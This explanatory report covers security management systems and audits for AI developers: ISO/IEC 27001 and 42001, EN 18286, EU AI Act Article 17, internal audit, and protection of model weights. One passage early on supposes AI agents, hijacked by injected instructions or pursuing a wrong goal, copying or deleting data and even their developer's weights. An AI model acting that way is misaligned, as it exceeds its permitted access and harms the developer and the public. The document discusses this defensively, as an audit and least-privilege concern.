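# Management-system and periodic audit requirements for AI security

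## AI security, management systems and audits: the basic terms

Management-system and periodic audit requirements are rules that make an organisation manage a risk through a continuing process and let outsiders check that process at fixed intervals. They appear in laws, contracts and technical standards. Governments have used such rules for food, chemicals and pollution for decades. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, follows the same pattern, and legislators have begun to write similar rules for companies that train advanced AI models (the Illinois audit law is one example). The security rules are intended to reduce theft and sabotage by requiring companies to examine their own security and then have others examine it.

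### What AI security protects, and from whom

AI security means protecting AI models, their weights, data, code and computing infrastructure from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they get most of the attention because anyone who copies them can run the model. RAND, an American policy research organisation, called them an AI company's "crown jewels" in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, because they embody large investments in data, algorithms and computing power, and because a thief could abuse them with almost no restraint. A developer can ban customers who misuse its model, but it has no such control over a stolen copy running on other machines.

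The other assets on the list matter too, because someone who alters the training data can change what a model learns, and someone who controls the computing infrastructure can often reach everything stored on it. Know-how is the hardest asset to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress, some of which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. RAND considers them far harder to contain than weights, because a company can keep its weights in a few guarded places but can't do the same with what its engineers know.

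Attackers differ greatly in their resources. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of the 2024 report that its chief executive co-wrote, describes a range from opportunistic criminals after money to highly resourced state operations. It counts 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights and describes five levels of security. A developer's defences can be sound against a criminal gang and nearly useless against a foreign intelligence service, so a claim that the weights are secure means little unless it specifies the attacker.

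Insiders already have some of the access that an outsider would have to gain. *Foundational Security Practices*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, covers both negligent and malicious employees. One of its remedies is to require two or more administrators to act together to carry out security-critical operations.

AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks on its own, can also pose a threat from inside the developer's network. An agent that writes code or runs experiments there needs credentials, and it can copy, change or delete whatever those credentials give it access to. It might do so because an attacker has slipped it instructions, or because it is pursuing the wrong goal. The Forum's principle of least privilege (nobody gets more access than the job needs) applies to software components as well as people, so it already covers agents.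 Agents fit less neatly into the usual categories. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It lists theft of a model under information security and an AI system's pursuit of a wrong goal under unintended behaviour. An agent that copies its developer's weights belongs under both, so two audit teams could each leave it to the other.

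### Controls and management systems

A control is a single technical or organisational safeguard, such as multi-factor login or a background check. A rule can require a specific control, such as encrypting a model's weights. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this for stored weights and gives an example of a suitable encryption standard. With such a rule, the company and the inspector both know what counts as compliance, and it is quick to check. But the rule covers only what its drafters thought of. The chips that run a model need the weights unencrypted, so an intruder who reaches a running server may be able to steal them even if the company fully complies.

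A management system is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments, checks and corrections by which an organisation chooses its controls and keeps them working. A rule that requires one prescribes the steps for choosing controls but leaves the choice to the company. Suppose a developer following these steps for its model weights traces every copy and finds that researchers keep some on a test cluster with looser logins than the main one. It judges how likely a theft from there is and how bad it would be, then chooses a response, such as moving the copies or tightening the logins. Some months later it checks whether the change has held. If the researchers have found a way round it, the company corrects that and starts again. This loop is usually called plan-do-check-act.

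*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains why a legislator might prefer this approach to a list of safeguards. A regulator can intervene in a firm's planning, its actions or its results. Prescribing actions works when firms are similar and their technology is stable, and prescribing results works when the government can measure them at a reasonable cost. Where neither condition holds, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong case for regulating planning, since firms generally know more about their own hazards than officials do. Firms will not always use that knowledge on their own, because their interests only partly match the public's. A developer whose model weights are stolen loses a commercial advantage, but its accounts do not include the costs to the people the thief then attacks.

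AI security fits this analysis fairly well. Results are hard to measure because copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a year without a known theft may include an undetected one. The technology also changes fast. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, extend the argument to AI in general, which they consider too varied and changeable for fixed rules. However, their main examples are self-driving cars, social media and biased classification software. The point about variety applies less well to stolen weights, because few companies train frontier models and they guard similar things. The case for management rules in AI security therefore depends mostly on how fast the technology changes.

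Coglianese and Crum accept that prescriptive rules can require particular well-understood practices alongside the management duty, and multi-factor login looks like an obvious candidate. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) also wanted to combine a broad approach with specific controls. They favoured organising security around broad functions, which protect "even as technologies change", but conceded that such functions make it hard to judge whether a company has covered the threats it faces. So they also called for a detailed catalogue of controls for frontier AI, modelled on the US government's list of about 1,000 for ordinary cybersecurity.

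Legislators already require risk management in other areas of AI. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) quotes the EU AI Act's requirement that providers of high-risk systems run risk management as a "continuous iterative process". Such a requirement is hard to enforce. An inspector can see whether a file is encrypted, but has to judge whether a company has managed its risks well, and Coglianese and Lazer stress how ambiguous "good management" is. Enforcement therefore needs a competent person to inspect the company.

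### Audits, certificates and inspections

An audit is a systematic comparison of evidence with stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The general manual for this work is *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The audit criteria can be a standard, a law, a contract or the company's own policy. The scope sets out which sites, units and activities the auditor examines, and for what period. ISO defines a nonconformity as a failure to fulfil a requirement. Auditors commonly grade it major or minor, and the organisation must correct it. Because time and money are limited, auditors work from samples, and ISO warns in the 2018 edition of the guidelines that the sampling is closely related to how much confidence the conclusions deserve.

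In an internal (first-party) audit, an organisation examines itself. The audit is still internal if a consultant does it on the organisation's behalf and under its control, according to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field. In a customer (second-party) audit, a buyer examines a supplier. For example, a bank that wants to run a developer's model on its clients' records might send its own security staff to examine the developer. An independent (third-party) audit is done by a body that neither provides the thing under examination nor has an interest in using it. Brundage and colleagues want independent audits for frontier AI because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, which limits what publication can achieve, and because companies that assess themselves have a poor record in other industries.

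Certification is a statement by an independent auditor, called a certification body, that a management system meets a standard. It is valid for a fixed term, usually with shorter surveillance audits during that term to check that the system still works. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) mentions programmes for information security, environmental management and food safety. ISO/IEC use "attestation" for any formal statement that something meets its requirements, which makes certification one kind of attestation. Companies that buy software services usually use the word more narrowly, for an accountant's signed opinion on a company's description of its own controls, as in a SOC 2 report. Accreditation is official recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. It is not a judgment about any particular company that the body has certified.

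Government inspection differs from all of these in its powers. In the American regimes that Coglianese and Lazer studied, food safety officials could read a meat plant's hazard plan and every record behind it, and take their own samples. Environmental inspectors could arrive at a chemical facility unannounced. A private auditor normally does such things only if the company agrees. ISO classes regulators' audits as third-party, while ISO/IEC list some regulators as second parties because they represent users' interests, but the difference in labels matters little.

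| Check | What it can conclude | Who may rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Whether staff follow the company's rules and the standards it has adopted | Managers and the board; for outsiders it is still the company's word |
| Customer audit | Whether a supplier meets this customer's requirements | The customer who ordered it |
| Certification | That a management system, within a stated scope, meets a standard | Anyone who sees the certificate, while it remains valid |
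| Attestation | Whether, in an accountant's opinion, the company has described its controls accurately | Customers and partners who receive the report |
| Government inspection | Whether the company complies with the law | The state, which can act on it, and through the state the public |
| Accreditation | That a certification body is competent and impartial | People deciding whether to trust that body's certificates |

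No row in the table contains the conclusion that a company is secure. ISO/IEC add that a statement of conformity gives no contractual or legal guarantee by itself. An audit gives people who cannot check for themselves a degree of justified confidence, called assurance, and that degree varies a lot. Brundage and colleagues, who have users, investors, insurers and policymakers in mind, describe a scale of assurance. At the lower end, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the top, auditors could rule out any deception that matters, but Brundage and colleagues consider this not yet feasible.

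### From requirement to fewer incidents

The argument for these requirements assumes that they change what people at the company actually do, and that those changes lead to fewer or smaller incidents. Evidence for one assumption is not evidence for the other. For example, a study might show that audited companies patch their servers sooner, but not whether they patch soon enough to stop the attackers who want the model weights. The first assumption can also fail without harm, when a careful company would have taken the same measures anyway.

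A more harmful failure is paper compliance, where a company writes its risk assessment, files it and carries on as before. Coglianese and Lazer expect this wherever a regulator cannot make firms take the public goal seriously, since good plans cost money to carry out. Some laws allow it. Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to draw up plans for using less and had a state-authorised planner certify each plan, but did not require the companies to follow them. An auditor who only compares documents will not notice that a company is ignoring its plan. Brundage and colleagues worry that AI auditing could likewise become a "checkbox exercise".

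An audit can also be done honestly and thoroughly but cover the wrong systems. If its scope includes the office network but the model weights sit on a research cluster outside that scope, the certificate is accurate but nearly irrelevant to the security of the weights. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an abstraction error, which means treating one part, such as a component tested in isolation, as if it represented the whole organisation.

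Auditing a frontier AI developer takes expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and a single firm may not have all of it. A developer that picks its own auditor can also choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose countering this with standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms.

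Good auditors cannot make up for bad criteria. A company's own policy can serve as the criterion, so a developer that promises very little can pass every time. Even a demanding external standard may be designed for the wrong attacker. For example, a company can meet every control in a standard designed to stop criminals and still be vulnerable to a state.

Audit findings also go out of date. The American rule on chemical process safety, as Coglianese and Lazer describe it, requires companies to certify their operating procedures every year and audit compliance every three years. That schedule may suit a plant whose equipment rarely changes, but AI developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues think an audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, although findings about slower-moving matters such as governance should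 last longer. They want findings to lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold. An ordinary certificate remains valid until its printed expiry date unless the issuing body suspends or withdraws it.

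## How a security management system works under ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 breaks the plan-do-check-act loop into requirements that an auditor can check one at a time. The current text is ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022). No newer edition had appeared by August 2026, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 27001* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, although a 2024 amendment added a few words about climate change. The requirements in clauses 4 to 10 apply to organisations of any kind or size. An organisation that claims to meet the standard must meet all of them, but it can choose among the security controls listed in an annex.

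### The clauses in order

Under Clause 4, which covers context, the organisation identifies the internal and external issues that affect its security, who has an interest in it (such as customers, regulators and business partners), and which of their requirements it will meet through the management system. It then sets a written scope, which is the boundary within which everything else applies. When setting the scope, it has to consider how its work depends on other organisations, such as a cloud provider that hosts its training runs. ISO does not specify who signs the scope, but someone has to review and approve every document in the system.

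Clause 5 puts top management in charge. Senior executives set the security policy, provide the resources, and assign someone to report to them on how well the system works. The policy is the record this clause requires, and the annex also requires management to approve it.

Clause 6 covers planning, where most of the analysis happens. The organisation first writes down how it will assess risks and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the information in scope and names an owner for each one. It estimates each risk's consequences and realistic likelihood, uses them to determine a level of risk, and compares that level with what it has said it will accept. Companies commonly record the results in a table called a risk register. For risks that need treatment, the organisation decides which controls are necessary and writes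 a plan for putting them in place. The risk owners must approve the plan and accept whatever risk remains. Clause 6 also requires written security objectives, measurable where practicable, each with a responsible person and a completion date.

Clause 7 covers support. The organisation decides what skills its security work needs and keeps evidence that the people doing it have them. It also makes staff aware of the policy, and it controls who can read and change its documents.

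Under clause 8 (operation), the organisation carries out the plan and records the results. It must repeat the risk assessment at planned intervals and whenever a significant change is proposed or occurs. A new training cluster would presumably count as a significant change. ISO does not specify who must sign these records or those in clause 7.

Clause 9 requires three kinds of check. First, the organisation decides what to measure, how, and who will do it, then measures how its controls perform. Second, internal auditors examine whether the system meets the standard and the organisation's own rules, and whether people follow it. The auditors must be impartial, and they report to "relevant management". Third, top management reviews the measurements, audit results, risk assessments and feedback from outsiders, and records what it decides to change. ISO does not specify how often any of these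 checks must take place.

Clause 10 applies when a check turns up a nonconformity. The organisation corrects the fault, deals with its consequences and looks for its cause. It also checks whether the same fault could exist elsewhere, and later reviews whether the remedy worked. It keeps a record of the fault, the action and the result, though again the standard does not prescribe who signs it. ISO27001security, a website for practitioners, counts 14 items of documentation that certification explicitly requires across all these clauses.

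### The annex and the statement of applicability

Annex A lists 93 reference controls in four groups: 37 organisational controls (such as supplier agreements and incident plans), 8 people controls (such as background checks), 14 physical controls (such as entry controls and safe disposal of equipment) and 34 technological controls (such as logging and restrictions on administrator accounts). The 2013 edition had 114. According to the American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison*, ISO merged 56 of those into 24 and added 11.

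Most of the controls are a sentence long and leave the details open. The cryptography control, for instance, calls for rules on using cryptography effectively but specifies no algorithm or key length. No control mentions AI models. One covers access to source code, but model weights are covered only by general wording about information and associated assets.

Siponen and Willison, in *Information security management standards*, similarly criticised several earlier guidelines as too generic to reflect the different security needs of different organisations. These included BS 7799, the British standard from which ISO/IEC 27001 developed. The 2022 text of ISO/IEC 27001 partly meets this objection by requiring an organisation to first determine the controls its own risks call for, which it can take from any source or design itself. The organisation then compares these controls with the annex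 to check that it hasn't left out any it needs.

The organisation records the outcome in a statement of applicability, which lists every control it considers necessary, why each is necessary, and whether it is in place yet. The organisation may exclude an annex control, but the statement must give a reason. A developer that writes all its own software can justify excluding the control on outsourced development in one line. It would struggle to justify excluding logging, because almost any honest risk assessment would show a need for it.

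An outsider can learn more from this statement than from the certificate, including which necessary controls the company has yet to implement. OpenAI lists its statement on its *Trust Portal*.

### One risk through a full year

In this invented example, a company with 400 employees develops frontier models. In January it sets the scope of its security management system, which includes the research cluster where it trains and stores unreleased models. It enters "theft of unreleased model weights by an insider" in its risk register and makes the head of research infrastructure the risk owner.

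The company scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them, and it has decided to accept no score above 10. The assessors put the likelihood of theft at 3 because sixty people can read the weights and nobody would notice a large copy leaving the network. They put the impact at 5 because the company could never get a stolen copy back. The score is therefore 15, so the risk needs treatment.

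The owner picks four controls:

- The number of people who can read the weights falls from 60 to 12.
- Two people must approve any copy that leaves the cluster.
- An alarm goes off when someone sends an unusually large amount of data out of the network.
- Everyone who keeps access goes through a new background check.

All four have counterparts in the annex, under headings such as privileged access and data leakage prevention, and the company enters them in its statement of applicability. The company expects them to lower the likelihood to 2 and the score to 10. In February the risk owner approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk in writing.

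The controls are running by the end of April. In May the security team tries to send a dummy file as large as the weights to an outside server. The alarm goes off after four minutes and an engineer cuts the connection. The team also reports every month how many people have access, and the number stays at 12.

In September an internal auditor who had no part in designing the controls checks that number. She takes the list of accounts directly from the cluster and finds 19. Seven researchers had moved to other projects since April, and their replacements had taken their places on the approved list, but nobody had closed the old accounts. The monthly report didn't include them because it counted only the names on the approved list. The company's own rules require access to end when a person changes role, so she records a nonconformity.

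The company closes the seven accounts the same day, searches the transfer logs and finds no copying. It traces the problem to the personnel system, which alerts the cluster's administrators when someone leaves the company but not when someone changes teams. The company changes its rules so that access expires after 90 days unless a manager renews it. It also finds the same gap in the code repository and closes another 11 accounts there. In December the auditor counts again and finds 12 accounts on the cluster.

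Top management reviews all this later that month and concludes that the likelihood had been closer to 3 than 2 for part of the year, so the company had unknowingly exceeded its own limit. It changes the monthly measure to count actual accounts, and the January risk assessment starts from the corrected figures. If the company is certified, an outside auditor examines the same records on a separate schedule.

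### Where the process breaks

The company could have drawn the boundary around its commercial product and left its research cluster out of scope. OpenAI describes its certificate in terms of products. Its *Security & privacy* page says the certificate covers the management system supporting the API (the interface through which developers use the models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) also lists only products, not research or training clusters. Those clusters could still be inside the boundary, since products and research may share infrastructure, but the list does not show whether they are. Anthropic names the same certification in a help article about its commercial products, but the article does not give the scope.

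Such scopes arguably suit the certificate's main readers, business customers who want to know whether their data is safe in a particular product. The standard also requires the company to consider dependencies, which for a product that runs on a model include the place where the weights were made. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* go further and instruct auditors to verify that the scope covers training environments. But *The ISO/IEC 27001 information security management standard*, by Culot, Nassimbeni and colleagues, reviews 96 works on the standard published up to 2020. Some of them reported that many implementations fail because the organisation handles shared assets haphazardly or overlooks its dependence on outside suppliers. A large customer can ask for a wider scope before it signs a contract, but the people whom a thief might attack with stolen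 weights cannot. A law that relies on certification to protect them would therefore have to specify that the weights are in scope.

Management can also accept a risk. The invented company set its own limit of 10. If it had chosen 15, it could have left all 60 people with access and still had a good case that it met the standard. Defenders regard this freedom as a strength. Culot and colleagues cite researchers who praise the standard's flexibility, and they report that the Australian government preferred it to other security standards because it could accommodate local legal requirements. Besides, no company can remove every risk, so someone has to decide which to accept, and a written acceptance by a named owner at least makes clear who decided. That argument is persuasive when the company itself bears the loss.

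If an AI model's weights are stolen, people outside the organization may bear much of the harm. ISO/IEC 27001 lets the organization decide how much risk to accept, but clause 4 brings legal requirements into the system, so a legislator could set a limit.

The scores may rest on little evidence. The assessors in the example knew how many people had access, but they had no statistics on how often insiders steal weights. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that historical data on frontier AI risks is limited, so developers must often rely on forecasts. ISO asks for valid and comparable results but doesn't supply a method, and Culot and colleagues found reports that the lack of a method can make the risk analysis inaccurate. Combining two rough estimates into one number also hides differences between risks. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025),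 in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, include an illustrative risk register in which the theft of weights by a state, a catastrophic AI-enabled cyberattack and help with weapons of mass destruction all score 15.

The best defense of risk scoring is that it only has to rank risks sensibly and make people write down their reasons. Schuett adds that there are robust ways to make forecasts more accurate. Scores may therefore be enough for deciding what to fix first, but they cannot support a claim that the remaining risk is low. In the example, the cut from 60 readers to 12 is much better evidence of improvement than the drop in the score from 15 to 10.

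Compliance with ISO/IEC 27001 can also exist only on paper. Culot and colleagues quote one study that describes some adoption as "cosmetic and not substantial", though they found little research on how common this is. *Information Security Standards Focus on the Existence of Process, Not Its Content*, a technical opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, makes the general point that a company can have the prescribed processes without achieving their goals.

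In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for both ISO 27001 and SOC 2, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, describes the accuser as a former client. Shnider (2026), an executive at the assessment firm Coalfire, summarises allegations that nearly 500 accounts had identical risk assessments and that there were notes from board meetings that never happened. Delve denies the claims. It told critics that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions and that its supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates.

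Defenders of the standard can fairly say that fabricated records violate it, because Clause 9 requires the organisation to evaluate whether its system is effective and internal auditors to check that people have put it into practice. These checks only catch fabrication if the auditor looks for evidence beyond the documents, as the auditor in the example did when she took the account list from the cluster.

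### An internal audit function that reports to the board

The auditor in the example might report to the head of security, whose own team produced the misleading monthly figure. ISO permits this as long as the audit is impartial. A corporate internal audit function is more independent. It is a permanent team that reports to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee, and senior management does not control it.

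Schuett explains internal audit's place through the Three Lines Model, which most listed companies use. The first line builds and sells the product and is responsible for managing its risks. The second line consists of specialists in areas such as security and compliance, who support and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in running the business. A security team that tests its own alarm does useful work, but it has a reason to want a good result and will tend to test for the failures it already had in mind.

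The board needs internal audit, the third line, because its non-executive members work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. The chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, reports how far the board can trust those figures. Schuett saw no public sign that frontier developers had an internal audit function. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing outside checks covered company-wide governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. Their paper discusses four choices a developer would face in setting up an internal audit function.

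Auditors can examine the models, the systems around them, or the governance above them. Systems audits cover protection of the weights, since even a perfect audit of a model's behaviour would not show whether someone could steal it. Governance audits are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they can miss the actual state of the technical systems. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had documented risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

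The developer also has to decide who does the audit. Employees know the systems and can examine them without sharing secrets outside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. Staff who move from a security team into audit would need a cooling-off period before they examine controls they helped design. An outside firm looks more independent, but it knows the company less well and needs access to sensitive information. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in specialists and decides what each may see.

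They describe annual audits of high-risk areas as the professional norm but doubt that this is enough where models and teams change so quickly. They suggest adding continuous automated checks and quick reviews, lasting six to eight weeks, after incidents. In the invented company, a daily comparison of the approved list with the cluster's accounts would have exposed the first forgotten account within a day.

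The hardest choice is how much access to give auditors. Auditors who read only policies and procedures can judge whether a control is well designed but not whether it works. For that they need interviews, incident records and often technical material such as logs. Yet every auditor who can reach the weights is another insider who could steal them. Gomez and colleagues would therefore apply least privilege to auditors too. The most sensitive material would stay in a clean room, a closed environment with no outside network connection, where auditors cannot export data and the developer logs everything they do. If a developer still refuses technical access, Gomez and colleagues want auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain what they could not check.

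This is only a proposed design, which Gomez and colleagues do not test at a developer. Schuett warns that internal audit slows work down, that its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognise bad practice, and that senior management can capture it. A chief audit executive who formally reports to the board but relies on the chief executive for budget and promotion may find it hard to deliver bad news.

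## Management-system standards written for AI

ISO/IEC 27001 treats model weights like any other valuable information. Standards bodies have since written management standards specifically for AI, but mainly to protect people from harmful AI systems. Only a small part of these standards deals with theft and sabotage of the systems themselves, so a company that wants auditors to check its AI security needs more detailed controls from elsewhere.

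### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 for organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. Clauses 4 to 10 have the same headings as in ISO/IEC 27001, from context to improvement. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that ISO uses a common structure for its management standards so that organisations can combine them. A company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can therefore extend its existing risk process, internal audits and management reviews to cover AI. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets rules for the bodies that certify companies.

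The main new requirement is an AI system impact assessment. The organisation must assess how the system could affect individuals, groups and society when people use it as intended or misuse it in foreseeable ways, then record the result and consider it in its risk assessment. This partly answers the objection that a company can rate the theft of its weights by its own losses alone, since the assessment could naturally include the harm a thief could do. But the requirement is about deploying and using the system, so a company could plausibly argue that it doesn't cover a stolen copy running elsewhere.

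Annex A has 38 controls under nine headings, including data, the system's life cycle and relations with suppliers. The organisation chooses among them through a statement of applicability, as under ISO/IEC 27001. No control is specifically about stolen weights or attacks on models. The closest is the implementation guidance on monitoring, which lists data poisoning (inserting corrupted examples into the training data), model stealing and model inversion (working out the training data from a model's answers) as threats to consider.

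It was reasonable to leave security to ISO/IEC 27001, but its controls don't mention AI models either. A company can therefore hold both certificates even if no auditor has asked how it would notice poisoned training data. Whether an auditor asks depends on the company's own risk assessment and how much the auditor knows about AI.

### What Article 17 requires

The EU AI Act classes two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and biometric identification. The second generally covers AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as the one on medical devices, if the product requires outside assessment. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a documented quality management system. Providers of general-purpose models have separate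 duties, so a frontier developer comes under Article 17 only if it also provides a high-risk system.

Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, compared six of the main items in Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. They work for BSI, the British standards body, which sells certification and so benefits when companies think they need another standard, but the gaps they found are easy to confirm in the texts. The table below extends their comparison to all thirteen points of Article 17.

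| Article 17 requires | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment and changes to the system | Missing | Missing |
| (b), (c), (d) Procedures for design, development, quality control and testing of the system | General product controls, with nothing specific to AI | Requirements for the process; the company can exclude individual controls |
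| (e) The technical standards the provider applies, and how it fills any gaps in them | Standards can feed into a design, but no duty to fill gaps against the Act | No duty to fill gaps against the Act |
| (f) Data management, from collection and labelling to retention | Missing | Data controls that the company can exclude |
| (g) The risk management system that Article 9 prescribes | Risks to the quality system's own results | Risk and impact assessments, but not in the form Article 9 prescribes |
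| (h) Monitoring of the system after sale | Missing | Evaluation of the organisation's performance, not of each system on the market |
| (i) Reporting of serious incidents to authorities | Missing | Missing |
| (j) Communication with authorities, notified bodies and customers | Customers only | No procedure for dealing with authorities or notified bodies |
| (k) Record-keeping | Largely covered | Largely covered |
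| (l) Resources, including security of supply | Largely covered | Largely covered |
| (m) Responsibilities of managers and staff | Largely covered | Largely covered |

"Security of supply" in point (l) means that the provider can keep getting what it needs, such as components or computing power, not that its systems are protected from intruders.

### How EN 18286 fills the gaps

The Commission asked CEN-CENELEC, a pair of European standards bodies, for standards under the Act. They wrote EN 18286 to turn Article 17 into requirements that companies can implement and auditors can check. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* calls it the first harmonised European standard for the Act.

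In EN 18286, quality means fulfilling legal requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas in ISO's vocabulary it means how well something fulfils the requirements of customers and other interested parties. Under EN 18286, a hiring tool could meet every employer's requirements and still fail on quality because it unlawfully rejects disabled applicants.

The two standards also differ in what an audit covers. Naderi and colleagues describe ISO/IEC 42001 as assurance about an organisation and EN 18286 as assurance about a defined set of AI systems. A company that provides a hiring tool, a credit scorer and an exam grader can use one set of policies and one management review for all three, but it has to keep separate evidence of each system's requirements, tests, technical documentation and monitoring. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap between the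 two standards as high in every management clause and weakest in these product-level controls.

CEN-CENELEC put the draft standard out for comment in October 2025, and some details changed later. Under that draft, according to CMS, a provider first identifies the laws that apply and writes a compliance strategy. It turns its legal duties into testable requirements, such as a minimum accuracy, and sets acceptance criteria before it runs the tests. It checks its suppliers, at their premises if necessary. After release, it monitors each AI system and reports serious incidents to the authorities within two days if critical infrastructure is affected, ten days if someone dies, and fifteen days in other cases.

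Internal audit, a familiar check from ISO/IEC 27001, is less prominent in the draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The draft's contents page lists clauses on review, improvement and planned changes, but none headed internal audit. Article 17 does not list internal audits either. A provider that runs ISO/IEC 42001 will already do internal audits, which is one good reason to use the two standards together.

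EN 18286 leaves most of the security detail to a companion cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, which was still a draft in July 2026. The companion is meant to support Article 15, which requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to alter their use or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The article names data poisoning, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality, so it gives auditors a much firmer basis for questions about attacks than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. But its purpose is to keep the high-risk system safe for the people it affects, and it does not set a level of protection for the weights against a determined thief.

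Companies outside the high-risk group can also use EN 18286, but they get less from it. Naderi and colleagues estimate that an auditor could fully assess about 47 per cent of the clauses for such a company and another 37 per cent with some reinterpretation. The remaining 16 per cent or so, including the compliance strategy and post-market monitoring, lose their meaning without the legal duties behind them. Naderi and colleagues conclude that the standard would work as a management tool for these companies but not as proof of legal conformity.

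### The legal standing of EN 18286

EN 18286 is now a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, so descriptions of it as a draft are out of date. Sources from 2026 disagree about its status, mainly because that status changed during the year. The BSI webinar, held on 21 July, still described the standard as unpublished and not yet cited. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and records that it took effect on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, from the Spanish engineering portal Ingenieros.es, reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

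Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must start by assuming that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. They can still investigate and show otherwise. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the Act before citing it.

It is less clear that the presumption covers Article 17. Under Article 40(1), as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system that follows cited standards is presumed to conform with Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, which sets requirements for the system itself, such as data quality and cybersecurity. Article 17 is in Section 3, which sets out the provider's duties. The European Commission described the presumption just as narrowly in a recital to its standardisation request, mentioning only Articles 9 to 15. Read literally, these texts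 give a provider no presumption that its quality management system meets Article 17, even though EN 18286 exists for that purpose.

There are good arguments for a broader reading. The Commission asked for a quality management standard, reviewed it and cited it, which would have achieved little if citation had no effect on Article 17. CMS also assumes that the presumption extends to the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. Recital 21 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, gives this view some support. It discusses companies that must comply with both Sections 2 and 3, and refers to harmonised standards that give a presumption of conformity with the Act's "requirements or obligations".

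A recital explains a law but cannot by itself extend a presumption that an operative article limits. The citation is strong evidence that the Commission considers EN 18286 a sound way to meet Article 17. A careful provider will still keep evidence for each of the thirteen points, so that it can show compliance without relying on the presumption.

Because of these legal effects, it also matters who writes the standards and how. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had called for more openness in the process.

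### What the 2026 amendments changed

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 17, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. The European Parliament and Council said they did this because standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare. A provider can follow EN 18286 now, but Article 17 will not require it to have a quality management system until December 2027 at the earliest.

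Many existing systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same type and model without new certification until it significantly changes the design. The exemption could give providers a reason to delay redesigns that would improve security, although routine security patches would not necessarily count as significant changes.

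The amendments also let all small and medium-sized companies run a simplified quality management system, which the original Act allowed only for the very smallest. AI in machinery moves to the separate machinery regulation. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to that regulation, including those of Article 17, to apply by August 2028.

### Periodic audits under Annex VII

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider has to complete a conformity assessment. Annex VII describes the version done by a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess products under EU law.

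The provider applies with a description of its quality management system, a list of the AI systems it covers and technical documentation for each. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17. It also examines each AI system's documentation and, where necessary, the training and test data. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself. When other ways of checking have failed, it can request access to the trained model, including its parameters. Like any auditor's access, this puts the weights at risk.

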